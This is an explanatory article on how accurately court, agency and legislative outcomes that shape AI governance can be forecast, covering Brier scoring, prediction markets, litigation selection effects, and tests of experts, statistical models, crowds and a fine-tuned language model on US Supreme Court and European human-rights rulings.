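# How accurately can the legal and regulatory outcomes that shape AI governance be forecast?

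## Which legal outcomes shape AI governance, and how is a forecast of one scored?

Legal forecasting means estimating how a court, jury, government agency or legislature will decide. Lawyers do it informally whenever they advise a client to settle or fight. Academic researchers, online forecasting communities and traders assign a probability to a stated outcome, so outsiders can check the forecast against the result. All of these groups can forecast parts of AI governance, the rules and institutions that limit how companies build, train and sell AI systems, because judges, jurors, regulators and legislators each decide some of it.

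Very few people usually decide a court case. On 29 September 2026, three judges of the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against Ross Intelligence, a startup that had built an AI legal search tool with material drawn from Thomson Reuters' summaries of court opinions. Thomson Reuters had sued more than six years earlier. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, this was the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, the doctrine that excuses some copying without permission.

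In a US federal civil case, a jury verdict comes from six to twelve laypeople, who typically deliberate for hours or days after a trial that may last weeks. In May 2026, one jury rejected Elon Musk's $150 billion suit against OpenAI (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

One or a few appointed officials make each agency decision, and there is often no fixed date for it. The European Commission, which has 27 members, asked for technical standards on high-risk AI systems about two years after proposing the EU's AI Act in 2021. By October 2026 it had not asked for any on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT series, according to the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), an overview the service keeps up to date.

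Hundreds of people take part in making a new law, and forecasting when it will take effect is separate from forecasting whether it will pass. The AI Act, which regulates AI systems by the risk they pose, became law in 2024, with most high-risk obligations due to start in August 2026. The Commission proposed amending it on 19 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament passed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, 2026). Parliament approved the change in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). Ministers from the member states adopted it two weeks later, a little over seven months after the proposal. High-risk rules now start in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover. The delay was partly because the standards bodies had missed two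 deadlines, so a forecaster who had read only the statute would have had the date wrong.

### What counts as yes

Scoring a forecast requires resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether a forecasting question counts as yes or no. For example, the European Parliament Research Service dates the adoption of the amending law to 29 May 2026, but Parliament voted on 16 June, and the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) is dated 29 June. A question on whether the law would pass by the end of May could therefore resolve yes or no depending on which official document was used, unless its criteria named one. This problem is harder to solve for yes-or-no contracts on complicated rulings.

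### Accuracy, base rates and the Brier score

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of yes-or-no predictions that turned out right. It ignores how confident the forecaster was in each prediction. Suppose a court reverses the lower court in 65% of its cases. That 65% is the base rate, or how often an outcome has occurred in similar past cases. If one forecaster always gives reversal a 100% chance and another always gives it 65%, both are right in 65 cases out of 100 and get the same accuracy score, even though the first was certain and wrong 35 times.

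The Brier score does separate them. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, gives the usual reference points of 0 for a perfect forecast and 0.25 for always saying 50%. The certain forecaster scores 0 in 65 cases and 1 in 35, for an average of 0.35, which is worse than always saying 50%. The second forecaster scores 0.35² = 0.1225 on each reversal and 0.65² = 0.4225 on each of the others, for an average of 0.65 × 0.1225 + 0.35 × 0.4225 = 0.2275.

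A third forecaster reads the cases and gives reversal a 75% chance in 80 of them and a 25% chance in the other 20, which amounts to 75% confidence that the lower court's decision will stand in those 20. If three quarters of each group go as predicted, the forecaster is right in 75 of the 100 cases and the Brier score is 0.75 × 0.0625 + 0.25 × 0.5625 = 0.1875.

This third forecaster is calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often events happen. Events given 70%, for example, happen about 70% of the time. The forecaster who always says 65% is also calibrated but gives no information about any particular case. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a now-standard way of splitting the Brier score that measures the difference between these two forecasters. As *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* explains, one part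 is uncertainty, the score of a forecaster who always reports the base rate. Miscalibration raises that score, and discrimination, the ability to sort likelier cases from less likely ones, lowers it.

| Forecaster | Accuracy | Uncertainty | Calibration penalty | Discrimination credit | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "reverse, 100%" | 65% | 0.2275 | 0.1225 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Always "reverse, 65%" | 65% | 0.2275 | 0 | 0 | 0.2275 |
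| "Reverse, 75%" or "reverse, 25%", by case | 75% | 0.2275 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.1875 |

The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe. If the true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p. Someone who believes 60% but says 90% to sound decisive can expect a score of 0.33 instead of 0.24. Accuracy gives no such incentive, because forecasts of 51% and 99% earn the same credit.

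The mathematician Niall MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, argues that Brier scores cannot be fairly compared across sets of events with different frequencies. If one bill in twenty becomes law, someone who forecasts 5% for every bill scores 0.0475 without distinguishing between them. A score of 0.19 shows skill on the court above but would be very poor on those bills. The useful comparison is always with the base-rate score on the same questions.

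A forecasting score means little if the forecaster could have known the outcome. An out-of-sample test tries a model on cases that were not used to build it, ideally ones decided later. Data leakage occurs when information about the outcome reaches a model that is supposed to predict it. With AI forecasters, this happens through the training text. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) describes an earlier test set whose questions resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, before the training data of newer language models ended. It proposes a benchmark that keeps adding new questions. Likewise, a model trained on news up to October 2026 cannot give a real forecast of the Ross ruling.

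### From a price to a probability

A crowd forecast combines the predictions of many people who do not trade with each other, for example by averaging them or taking a majority vote. Averaging helps under the Brier score purely because of how the score is calculated. MacKay notes that a group's average forecast always does at least as well as its members do on average. For example, if one person says 50%, another says 90%, and the event happens, their scores are 0.25 and 0.01, an average of 0.13. Their averaged forecast of 70% scores 0.09.

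A prediction market is an exchange where people trade event contracts, which pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose a contract on "the appeals court affirms" sells for 60 cents. A trader who thinks the chance is 75% expects to get back 75 cents, so they buy. A trader who thinks it is 40% sells, or buys the opposite contract. The price settles where the two sides balance. In markets with enough trading, a price of 60 cents is commonly read as a probability of about 60%, called the implied probability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026).

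In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, the economist Charles Manski objected to reading a market price as a probability. If traders care only about expected profit and stake similar sums, a 60-cent price balances the market when 60% of the money belongs to people who think the chance is above 60%. If those people all put the chance barely above 60% and everyone else thinks the event impossible, the average belief is about 36%. If they are all certain the event will happen and everyone else puts the chance just under 60%, the average is about 84%. The price is only the midpoint of that range. Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz answered in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* that the price is usually close to the average belief across a broad class of models, because the extreme patterns that Manski's bounds allow are unusual.

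*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) examines 353 million trades on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket and finds that prices of political contracts are too close to 50%. Le estimates from Kalshi data that a political contract trading at 70 cents a week before it resolves has roughly an 83% chance of paying out. Sports prices were close to calibrated in the last two days before an event. Le's political category covers elections and government policy but does not report court rulings separately, so the correction should be tested on rulings before it is applied to them. The results do show that the gap between a contract's price and its actual probability depends on the kind of event and the time left, and can exceed ten points.

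### Decided cases are not typical cases

Base rates come from decided cases, which differ from cases that settle or are dropped. The resulting distortion is called a selection effect. Priest and Klein (1984) gave the classic account of it in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*.

In their model, each dispute falls on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from what the law allows, and the plaintiff wins if the dispute falls past a certain point. Both sides know where that point is, but each estimates the dispute's position with some error and uses that estimate to work out the probability that the plaintiff will win. They go to trial only if the plaintiff's probability exceeds the defendant's by enough to outweigh the extra cost of a trial. With $1 million at stake and a trial costing the two sides together $200,000 more than a settlement, the gap has to exceed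 20 percentage points.

*The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, Klerman and Lee's 2025 review of the theory, uses an example to show why lopsided disputes settle, leaving close ones for trial. If the plaintiff's estimate falls on the dividing point and the defendant's falls one standard error to the defendant's side, the plaintiff sees a 50% chance of winning and the defendant sees 16%. With a gap of 34 points, they go to trial. If both estimates are two standard errors further towards the defendant, the parties disagree about the facts as much as before, but the probabilities are 2.2% and 0.1%. The gap is then about two points, and they settle. If the parties have equal stakes, the plaintiff's win rate at trial approaches 50% as they get better at judging their cases, regardless of the legal standard.

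The evidence for selection is much stronger than the evidence for a 50% win rate. Klerman and Lee cite a study of medical malpractice claims in which 10% of the claims that expert reviewers judged to involve a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of those judged not to. One study of New York cases found little or no selection, but it is an exception. Nearly all studies of win rates find something other than 50%. Priest and Klein thought that about 99% of US cases settled, which would be close to their limiting case. Later work puts the figure nearer two thirds, since judges end many suits on motions. Researchers have also tested the argument with a statistical model of the US Supreme Court.

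When the defendant has more to lose than the plaintiff has to gain, the model implies that plaintiffs win fewer than half of the cases that reach a decision. An AI developer sued by one author over its training data may well be in that position, because a loss would encourage other authors to sue. Too few AI cases have been decided to test the prediction.

It helps forecasters to ask separately whether a suit will settle and who would win if it did not. Suppose a suit has a 60% chance of settling, and the plaintiff would win half the time if it did not. The 50% is a conditional forecast, meaning that it assumes the suit doesn't settle, so nobody can score it if the suit does. The chance that a court actually rules for the plaintiff is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. These two numbers are easy to confuse. Selection also limits how well anyone can score. On cases that are near even odds, as far as outsiders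 can tell, even an excellent forecaster will have a Brier score close to 0.25.

### How many calls make a track record

A single correct call is weak evidence of skill, though people often cite one as proof. Suppose a call is equally likely to have come from a forecaster who is right 70% of the time or one who is right 80% of the time. If the call is correct, the probability that the better forecaster made it rises only from 50% to 53%, because a correct call is 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, times as likely from that forecaster. Ten correct calls in a row from the same forecaster raise it only to about 79%.

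Telling the two apart reliably takes far more questions. By the usual statistical standard (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), testing whether one person's record is better than a known 70% takes about 150 resolved questions. Comparing two people who answered separate sets of questions takes roughly 290 each. It takes fewer if both answered the same questions and mostly agreed.

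Published calculations also suggest that it takes many questions to tell forecasters of different skill apart. In MacKay's example, every event has a 50% chance of happening, and a forecaster whose probabilities are off by 10 points still has a 16% chance of outscoring someone who knows the true odds over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. In *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, a simulation published in the journal of the forecasting platform Metaculus, 100 questions revealed a fairly large difference in skill less than half the time. When the difference is slight, *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, estimates that it takes 2,200 to 15,500 predictions to distinguish an agent from the market consensus.

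All these figures assume that the questions are independent, and legal questions about AI often are not. Many copyright suits against AI developers depend on the same fair use doctrine, so one appellate ruling can decide many forecasts at once, and twenty correct forecasts may be only as much evidence of skill as two or three independent ones. The first US appellate ruling on AI training came in September 2026, so nobody has a long record of forecasting such appeals. Evidence of forecasting skill has to come from courts with a longer history of decisions, of which the US Supreme Court is the best studied.

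## How well do experts, statistical models and crowds predict US Supreme Court rulings?

The Supreme Court now decides fewer than sixty argued cases in most terms, which start in October and usually end by early July. Parties that lost in a lower court send it thousands of petitions a year, and it generally takes a case when at least four of the nine justices want to hear it. The justices read written arguments, question each side's lawyer in public, and vote to affirm or reverse the lower court's decision. A forecaster can predict the outcome of the case, the nine individual votes, or both.

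The simplest forecasting method is to predict reversal in every case. Justices have little reason to hear a case if they think the lower court decided it correctly, so most of the cases they take end in reversal. The side that asked for the hearing has historically won at least 66% of the time (Feldman, 2026, *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*). A method has to beat this rule to be worth using, and some well-known ones barely do.

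### The 2002 contest

Before the 2002 term, political scientists Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn and law professors Theodore Ruger and Pauline Kim set out to test a statistical model against legal experts on every case the Court would hear argued that term. They posted both sets of forecasts online before each argument. Ruger, Kim and colleagues reported the results to lawyers in *The supreme court forecasting project*, and Martin, Quinn and colleagues reported them to political scientists in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*.

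Legal expertise has no precise measure, so the team chose experts by reading their writings, checking their training and asking colleagues for names. The 83 participants were 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers. Thirty-eight had clerked for a Supreme Court justice and 33 held endowed chairs. Each forecast one or more cases in their own field, without discussing a case with the other experts forecasting it. The team gave them the lower court's opinion and references to the parties' briefs, and they could use any other source. They had to answer "affirm" or "reverse" for the Court and for each justice.

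The model was a set of classification trees. A classification tree sorts cases with a series of simple questions, then gives each group the outcome that was most common among similar past cases. The team built the trees from all 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided together. They used six facts about each case, all available before argument:

- which circuit (regional appeals court) the case came from
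- the area of law
- the type of petitioner, the side asking for the hearing, such as an employer or the federal government
- the type of respondent, the other side
- whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative
- whether the petitioner argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional

The model's decision tree for Justice Sandra Day O'Connor in divided cases shows how crude the method was. If the lower court's ruling was liberal, the model forecast that she would vote to reverse, regardless of the case's other characteristics. In 2003 the Court ruled on two challenges to the use of race in admissions at the University of Michigan, one about the law school and one about undergraduates. The cases matched on all six characteristics the model used, so it gave the same forecast for both. It was right about O'Connor's vote in the undergraduate case and wrong in the law school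 case, where she wrote the opinion upholding the policy.

Even so, the model got 51 of 68 cases right, or 75.0%. The experts got 101 of their 171 forecasts of those cases right, or 59.1%. The two were about equally accurate on individual votes, at 66.7% for the model and 67.9% for the experts.

The gap on cases is less certain than it looks. The 59.1% counts each expert separately, and each case had only two or three. By majority vote, the experts were right on 40 cases, wrong on 21 and tied on 7, which is 58.8% correct if ties count as errors. If a tie-breaking expert had been right as often as the others, the figure would be 64.7%. Two equally good forecasters would differ by at least as much as 64.7% and the model's 75% about a quarter of the time by chance.

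The model predicted more case outcomes correctly than the experts, even though the two were about equally accurate on individual votes, because some votes are more likely to decide a case. The experts did best on the most liberal and most conservative justices and worst on those in the middle, above all O'Connor, who was often the deciding vote. The model did significantly better than the experts on O'Connor, Anthony Kennedy and William Rehnquist. Martin and colleagues also point out that the model gave equal weight to every past case, while lawyers learn to reason from a few leading ones. Most of the experts said afterwards that the circuit, the type of petitioner and the type of respondent, which made up half of the model's inputs, had not mattered to their forecasts.

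The experts did much better on technical questions of court procedure. In *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete*, about whether an employer could move a worker's lawsuit from state to federal court, all three experts correctly forecast a unanimous affirmance, while the model forecast a 5–4 reversal. The case depended on the wording of a statute, which was not among the six facts the model used.

The model has not performed well on a newer Court. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) rebuilt it for the 2024 term, simplifying it slightly because the Court's membership had changed too often for the original design. The rebuilt model predicted 72% of cases correctly, compared with 73% for always predicting "reverse".

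### A model for two centuries of cases

The 2002 model only worked while the same nine justices sat together. In *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (2016), Katz, Bommarito and Blackman set out to build one that would keep working as justices came and went. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a different random sample of the data. For each term from 1816 to 2015, they trained it only on earlier terms, so every forecast was tested on cases it had not seen.

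The model's inputs came from the Supreme Court Database, a hand-coded record of the Court's cases. They included the facts the 2002 team had used and many others, such as how often each justice had voted to reverse or had dissented, and how far the lower court's ruling was from that justice's usual political direction. The model correctly predicted 70.2% of about 28,000 case outcomes and 71.9% of about 240,000 justices' votes.

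How good that accuracy is depends on the period. Over the two centuries, the Court affirmed in 16,718 of these cases and reversed in 11,291, so always guessing "affirm" would have been right about 60% of the time. In the modern era, "reverse" became the better guess. Over the last hundred years of the data, the model beat the best simple rule, chosen with hindsight, by nearly 5%.

On the 2024 term, Stiglitz's rerun of the model got 75% of cases right, two points more than always predicting "reverse". That lead depended on knowing when each decision came, because one of the model's inputs is the time since oral argument, and the fastest rulings are nearly always unanimous. This input is fair to use in a forecast that is updated every week until the ruling, but it isn't available on the day of the argument. With only the inputs available that day, the model scored 73%, the same as always predicting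 "reverse".

### The crowd

Josh Blackman, who helped build that model, started an online prediction league called FantasySCOTUS in 2009. Anyone can join for free, forecast each justice's vote and revise those forecasts as a case proceeds. In its first term, 5,000 members made over 11,000 predictions, according to Reason (2011), and the top-ranked players got more than 75% of cases right.

An early comparison of a crowd with an expert was too small to show much. *FantasySCOTUS v. SCOTUSBlog* (Blackman, 2011) reported that the crowd correctly predicted 11 of the last 14 cases of the 2010 term (79%), while the Supreme Court lawyer Tom Goldstein correctly predicted 9 (64%). But Goldstein made no forecast in two of those cases. He was right in 75% of the 12 he did forecast, and the remaining gap could easily be due to chance.

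*Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) uses much more data, with 636,859 predictions by 7,284 people on 425 cases from the 2011 to 2016 terms. It counts only each participant's last forecast before a decision. The crowd is awkward to study because its membership changed so much. The average participant took part for barely more than one term, and only six people took part in all six.

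They then tested many ways to combine these players' predictions into one forecast. Some rules counted only players who had already predicted a minimum number of cases, or who ranked near the top in accuracy so far. Others gave more weight to the better players. Combining these options produced 277,201 crowds. Each could use only information available before the decision, such as the players' records up to that day.

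A simple majority vote of all players was right on 66.4% of cases, only slightly better than the 64.6% for always predicting "reverse". Following whichever player had the best record so far was no better, at 65.7%, because a player who has got two out of two cases right may just be lucky. Requiring at least five previous predictions raised that to 72.8%. The most accurate crowd, at 80.8%, was made up of the 22 top-ranked players with at least five previous predictions, with each player's vote counting about 10% less than that of the player ranked just above.

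Katz and colleagues chose that peak after the fact. Each forecast used only earlier information, but they picked the rule because it had the highest score out of 277,201 over the same six years. Nobody in 2011 could have known to use those settings, and some of the winning margin must be luck. They call the peak a ceiling. The average across all the crowds, about 74%, is a better guide to what a sensible rule picked in advance would have achieved. All but 8 of the crowds beat always predicting "reverse", so the finding that crowds help does not depend on the choice of rule.

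Later terms are a fairer test of whether about 80% accuracy is possible. The FantasySCOTUS crowd predicted 81% of cases correctly in the 2021 term (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Congratulations to Bill Corteal, the Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS OT 2021*) and 75% in the 2022 term (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Congratulations to Brady Kelly, the Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS OT 2022*). It scored 83% in the 2023 term and 76% in the 2024 term (Blackman, The Volokh Conspiracy, *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024*, 2025), for an average of 79% over the four terms. Blackman calls the 2024 term less predictable than some recent ones, but with fewer than sixty cases a year, chance alone would produce swings of five points either way.

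### A language model trained on the Court

Stiglitz, a law professor at Cornell, started with Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter language model that Meta released in July 2024. He fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on the justices' votes in the 2010 to 2023 terms, then tested it on the 2024 term. Together, these terms have about 1,000 decisions and 9,000 votes.

For each case, Stiglitz collected the lower court's decision, the briefs and the transcript of the oral argument. The useful parts would have been hard to pick out of the full text, so he first used other language models to extract the legal issues, the practical effects of each possible ruling, and how each justice had questioned each side. The fine-tuned model then estimated the probability that each justice would vote to reverse. To estimate the probability that the Court would reverse, Stiglitz simulated each case 10,000 times,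 allowing for correlation between the justices' votes, and counted how often a majority voted to reverse.

Stiglitz left out press commentary, other people's forecasts and the date of the decision, and fixed the model's forecast at the end of oral argument. He also avoided the common shortcut of randomly splitting cases from all years into training and test sets, which lets a model learn how the Court tended to rule in a term from some of its cases and use that to predict the rest. An earlier model by another team scored 74% on cases split this way. Stiglitz's design still has one possible leak. The language models that extracted the facts may have been trained on text about the 2024 rulings, which could have influenced their summaries.

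For the 2024 term, the model correctly predicted 74% of votes and 82% of cases, while the FantasySCOTUS crowd got about 80% of votes and 76% of cases right.

| Forecaster, 2024 term | Votes right | Cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% |
| 2002 contest's model, rebuilt | 68% | 72% |
| Random forest, inputs known at argument | 68% | 73% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 81% | 76% |
| Stiglitz's model without oral argument | 70% | 71% |
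| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |

The comparison with the crowd is uneven, because players could read the news and change their minds until the decision came.

Stiglitz also measured calibration, which earlier models of the Court had not reported. He sorted the vote forecasts into ten probability bands and compared the forecasts in each band with the actual share of votes to reverse. The average gap was 5.8 percentage points. When the model gave one side at least a 75% chance of winning a case, that side always won.

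The model's Brier score was 0.17 on votes and 0.16 on cases. A forecaster who always stated the term's actual base rate would have scored about 0.23 on votes and 0.20 on cases. The model's scores were better by roughly a quarter on votes and a fifth on cases, so it provided some information about individual cases, but only a modest amount. Stiglitz compares the model's score on votes with 0.35, the score of a forecaster who is certain of reversal every time, which is an easy baseline to beat.

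### Is 82% better than 76%?

One term has too few cases to show whether the model or the crowd is more accurate. Stiglitz's figures imply that the model predicted 46 of 56 cases correctly. Assuming it was equally likely to be right on every case, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 70% to 90%. The crowd predicted 42 of 55 correctly, which gives an interval of about 64% to 86%.

The model and the crowd forecast nearly the same cases, so a sharper test uses only the cases where one was right and the other wrong. The model was right in about four more cases than the crowd. The evidence for the model would be strongest if it got every case right that the crowd did, plus four more. Even then, if each disagreement were a coin toss, all four would go the same way one time in eight. With more disagreements and the same gap, the evidence would be weaker. Telling a true accuracy of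 82% from one of 76% on separate sets of cases would take about 720 cases in each set, or around thirteen terms.

The model may not be more accurate than always predicting "reverse". It correctly forecast 39 of the 41 reversals and 7 of the 15 affirmances. It therefore got seven cases right that the simple rule got wrong, and two wrong that the rule got right. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time. The crowd was only about one case better than the simple rule. The crowd's lead over the model in predicting individual votes is more likely to be real because it rests on about 500 votes, although the nine votes in a case are far from independent.

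Stiglitz also posted forecasts for the 2025 term online while its cases were pending. That term is now over, so scoring those forecasts would add a second term of evidence without the risk of leaks.

### What oral argument adds

The model predicted rulings better with data from oral argument, which many political scientists have regarded as a ceremony that changes little. When Stiglitz trained a second copy without that data, accuracy fell from 74% to 70% on votes and from 82% to 71% on cases. The second copy correctly predicted only 3 of the 15 affirmances and did slightly worse than always predicting reversal, so in this test the model's entire gain over that simple rule came from the argument data.

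Adding the argument data raised the model's accuracy by ten points or more for Sonia Sotomayor, Ketanji Brown Jackson and Neil Gorsuch. Without it, the model correctly predicted only about 55% of Gorsuch's votes. For Samuel Alito, Clarence Thomas, Amy Coney Barrett and Brett Kavanaugh, the data made almost no difference or slightly lowered accuracy.

Kirill Muzyka, who won the FantasySCOTUS league for the 2024 term, works in a similar way. A political science student from St. Petersburg with no US legal training, he relies mainly on oral argument and listens for friendly questions. He says justices press both sides on weak points but rarely help the side they are going to vote against. He finds Alito, Sotomayor and Jackson easy to read and Roberts, Thomas and Barrett harder. The model's results match his assessments of all of these justices except Alito and Roberts. Alito may show his views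 openly at argument without adding much to what a forecaster can already learn from his record.

The 2002 experts had to answer before oral argument, which may partly explain why they did poorly. Linda Greenhouse, who covered the Court for the *New York Times*, made forecasts in 16 of her reports on cases that term. Epstein's *Introduction to the Symposium* says that 12 were right, the same 75% as the model, and that Greenhouse had relied heavily on the oral arguments. But unlike the experts and the model, Greenhouse could choose which cases to predict.

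Oral argument can also mislead. In *Chatrie v. United States*, about police demands for the location records of every phone near a crime, the Associated Press reported after the argument that the Court seemed inclined to allow the practice. The justices then ruled 6–3 that obtaining Chatrie's location records was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which limits police searches. Feldman uses the case to warn against confidently predicting rulings from oral argument.

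### Which cases are hard

Stiglitz's model was right on 11 of 12 cases about judicial power, such as whether a court may hear a dispute, and on all 8 civil rights cases. It was right on only 6 of 10 criminal procedure cases, and without them its accuracy would have been 87%. Stiglitz suggests that criminal procedure law may depend more on judges' discretion, or that defendants facing prison may appeal on weaker and more unusual grounds than a business would. With so few cases in each group, the differences could be due to chance.

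The most relevant group of cases for AI companies is economic activity, where the Supreme Court Database puts copyright disputes. The model got 12 of 16 right. Its other scores for that group imply that it forecast "reverse" in all 16 cases, and the Court reversed in 12. It therefore did no better than always predicting reversal on the kind of case most likely to bring AI training before the justices.

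The model tended to err by predicting reversal. It missed five of the term's six unanimous affirmances, including *TikTok v. Garland*, in which the Court upheld a law forcing the sale or shutdown of the app in the United States. When the signals in a case were weak, the model predicted reversal, the most common outcome. Muzyka also found technical questions of statutory wording harder to predict than famous constitutional cases, because the justices often come to them without firm views.

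This helps explain why the most controversial cases, which the Court tends to release in June, were the easiest to predict. The model was right on about 90% of the cases released in June, compared with 67% for March, April and May. Many of the big June cases split the Court along familiar ideological lines, six conservatives against three liberals. The model and the crowd each correctly predicted 8 of the term's 9 cases with a 6–3 vote. On cases that ended 7–2, the model was right in 6 of 10 and the crowd in 5. Similar caution applies to general-purpose AI models, since *Predicting the Court* (2026) attributes much of their accuracy on votes to the Court's ordinary ideological alignment.

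All of these scores also simplify what it means to win. The 2002 team counted a case as a reversal if the justices overturned any part of the lower court's decision or sent the case back for another look. An AI developer could win by that definition while the legal question it cares about stays open. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026), Blackman says that court-watchers' interest has moved from who wins to how the Court rules. None of the studies above scored forecasts of that.

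### Do the cases look like coin flips?

Stiglitz also used calibrated probabilities to test Priest and Klein's theory that lopsided disputes settle and close ones go to court. The theory is about the odds before the decision, but earlier tests mostly looked at how often plaintiffs won. Plaintiffs could win 50% of cases because every case had an even chance, or because half were hopeless and half were certain to succeed.

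The model's probabilities of reversal clustered around an average of 65%, with few near either extreme. Stiglitz concludes that this largely supports the theory, after allowing for the justices' preference for taking cases they want to reverse.

That is weaker support than it seems. A forecaster who knows nothing about individual cases and always gives the base rate will also produce probabilities in the middle and no sure losers. That forecaster is also calibrated, so good calibration does not rule out this explanation. The model may have found these cases uncertain because they were, or because it lacked information that good lawyers had. The justices also choose which cases to hear, on top of any selection by settlement, and one court's argued cases can't separate the two effects. Stiglitz proposes a better test, which would compare the forecast odds of cases that reached the Supreme Court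 with the odds of cases that stopped at the appeals courts.

### Why this court is easier than most

The Supreme Court takes some of the hardest legal questions in the country, often because lower courts disagree about them. This should make it one of the least predictable courts, and Stiglitz thinks its cases are probably less predictable than lower courts' cases. But forecasters have unusual advantages in predicting its rulings.

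All nine justices normally hear every case, so a forecaster knows before the briefs arrive who will decide it. Federal appeals courts usually sit in panels of three. Some courts announce the judges' names a month or two before the argument, and others only that morning.

Each justice also leaves a long public record. The Court publishes how each justice voted, the justices usually sign their opinions, and a justice casts several hundred votes in ten years. Researchers have coded the votes by hand back to 1791, which has been done for few other courts. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which has final authority to interpret the EU's AI Act, publishes a single unsigned judgment and no dissents, so forecasters have no individual votes to learn from.

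Oral arguments are also public, and the transcripts show what each justice asked. Since the pandemic, each justice has had a turn to ask questions, which Muzyka thinks makes their views easier to infer.

These advantages weaken when the Court's members or the issues before it change. A new justice has no voting record on the Court, and the other justices may vote differently after the appointment. The models above learned from kinds of disputes that had come up many times, but the Court has not yet ruled on whether training an AI system on copyrighted work is fair use.

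## Do those results carry over to other courts and to AI forecasters?

Much of the research on predicting court decisions outside the United States concerns the European Court of Human Rights, which decides whether countries have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Panels of three, seven or seventeen judges hear its cases. The Court has no hand-coded database of votes like the US Supreme Court's, so researchers work from the text of its judgments. The Court publishes these online, and each covers the procedure, facts, legal reasoning and outcome in that order.

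Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016) published the first study of this kind, *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*. They used 584 judgments on torture, fair trials and private life, half of which found a violation. Their program broke the text into sequences of one to four words, grouped related sequences into topics, and learned which of these went with a violation. They trained it on 90% of the cases, tested it on the other 10%, and repeated this ten times so that each case was tested once. It was right 79% of the time on average, against 50% for guessing. The account of what had happened to the applicant was the most useful part of the judgment, giving about 76% accuracy on its own.

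A group at the University of Groningen then trained a similar program on more cases, covering nine articles of the Convention. They left out the judges' legal reasoning, which sometimes states the result, and the program was 75% accurate.

Both studies mixed cases from all years, a shortcut that Stiglitz avoided with the US Supreme Court. The Groningen group checked how much this mattered on the three articles with the most cases. Accuracy averaged 77% with the years mixed, but fell to between 58% and 68% when they trained only on earlier judgments and tested on later ones, declining as the gap between the two periods grew. A smaller training set with the years still mixed did almost as well as the full one, so most of the drop seems to come from the passage of time.

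The 50% baseline is also artificial, because the Court finds a violation in most of the cases it decides. *Predicting the Outcome of Judicial Decisions* (2019) used a realistic mix of cases across 12 articles. Its models were right 69% of the time, while always predicting the most common past outcome was right 87% of the time. Some models of the US Supreme Court also did worse than a similarly simple rule.

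### Classifying old judgments and forecasting new ones

All of these programs used text that the Court wrote after it knew the result. Aletras and colleagues acknowledged that the Court might phrase the facts to fit the outcome it preferred. They used judgments only because they had no access to the original applications or the parties' briefs.

Medvedeva and McBride (2023) state the objection most clearly in *Legal Judgment Prediction*. A lawyer advising a client does not yet have the judgment's description of the facts. During a case the two sides dispute the facts and witnesses change their accounts, and the judge then keeps only what matters under the applicable legal rule. A program that matches the finished description to the result is therefore classifying a decision rather than forecasting it. Of the 171 papers they reviewed, only 12 used data suited to forecasting. Some papers report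 accuracies of 98% or 99%, but among studies that gave a model only text available before the ruling, just one exceeded 70%.

In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues measured the difference between forecasting from finished judgments and forecasting from documents published before the ruling. When the Strasbourg court wants a government to answer a complaint, it publishes a summary of the complaint with questions for the government, often years before it rules. The team trained three models on the facts in finished judgments, then trained the same three on the earlier summaries of the same cases. Both times, they tested the models on cases from the year after the training data ended.

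| Year of ruling | Best accuracy from finished judgments | Best accuracy from earlier summaries | Always "violation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87% | 68% | 60% |
| 2019 | 92% | 67% | 58% |
| 2020 | 62% | 65% | 67% |

In 2018 and 2019, the real forecasts beat always predicting a violation by eight or nine points, and the models reading finished judgments beat it by 27 or more. Tests on 2016 and 2017 showed the same gap. In 2020, accuracy on finished judgments fell sharply, for reasons the team could not find, and none of the forecasting models beat always predicting a violation.

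Leakage may not explain the whole gap, because a model reading the summaries gets only the applicant's side, while the judgments draw on both. Length does not seem to explain the gap, since cutting the judgments to the length of the summaries made little difference.

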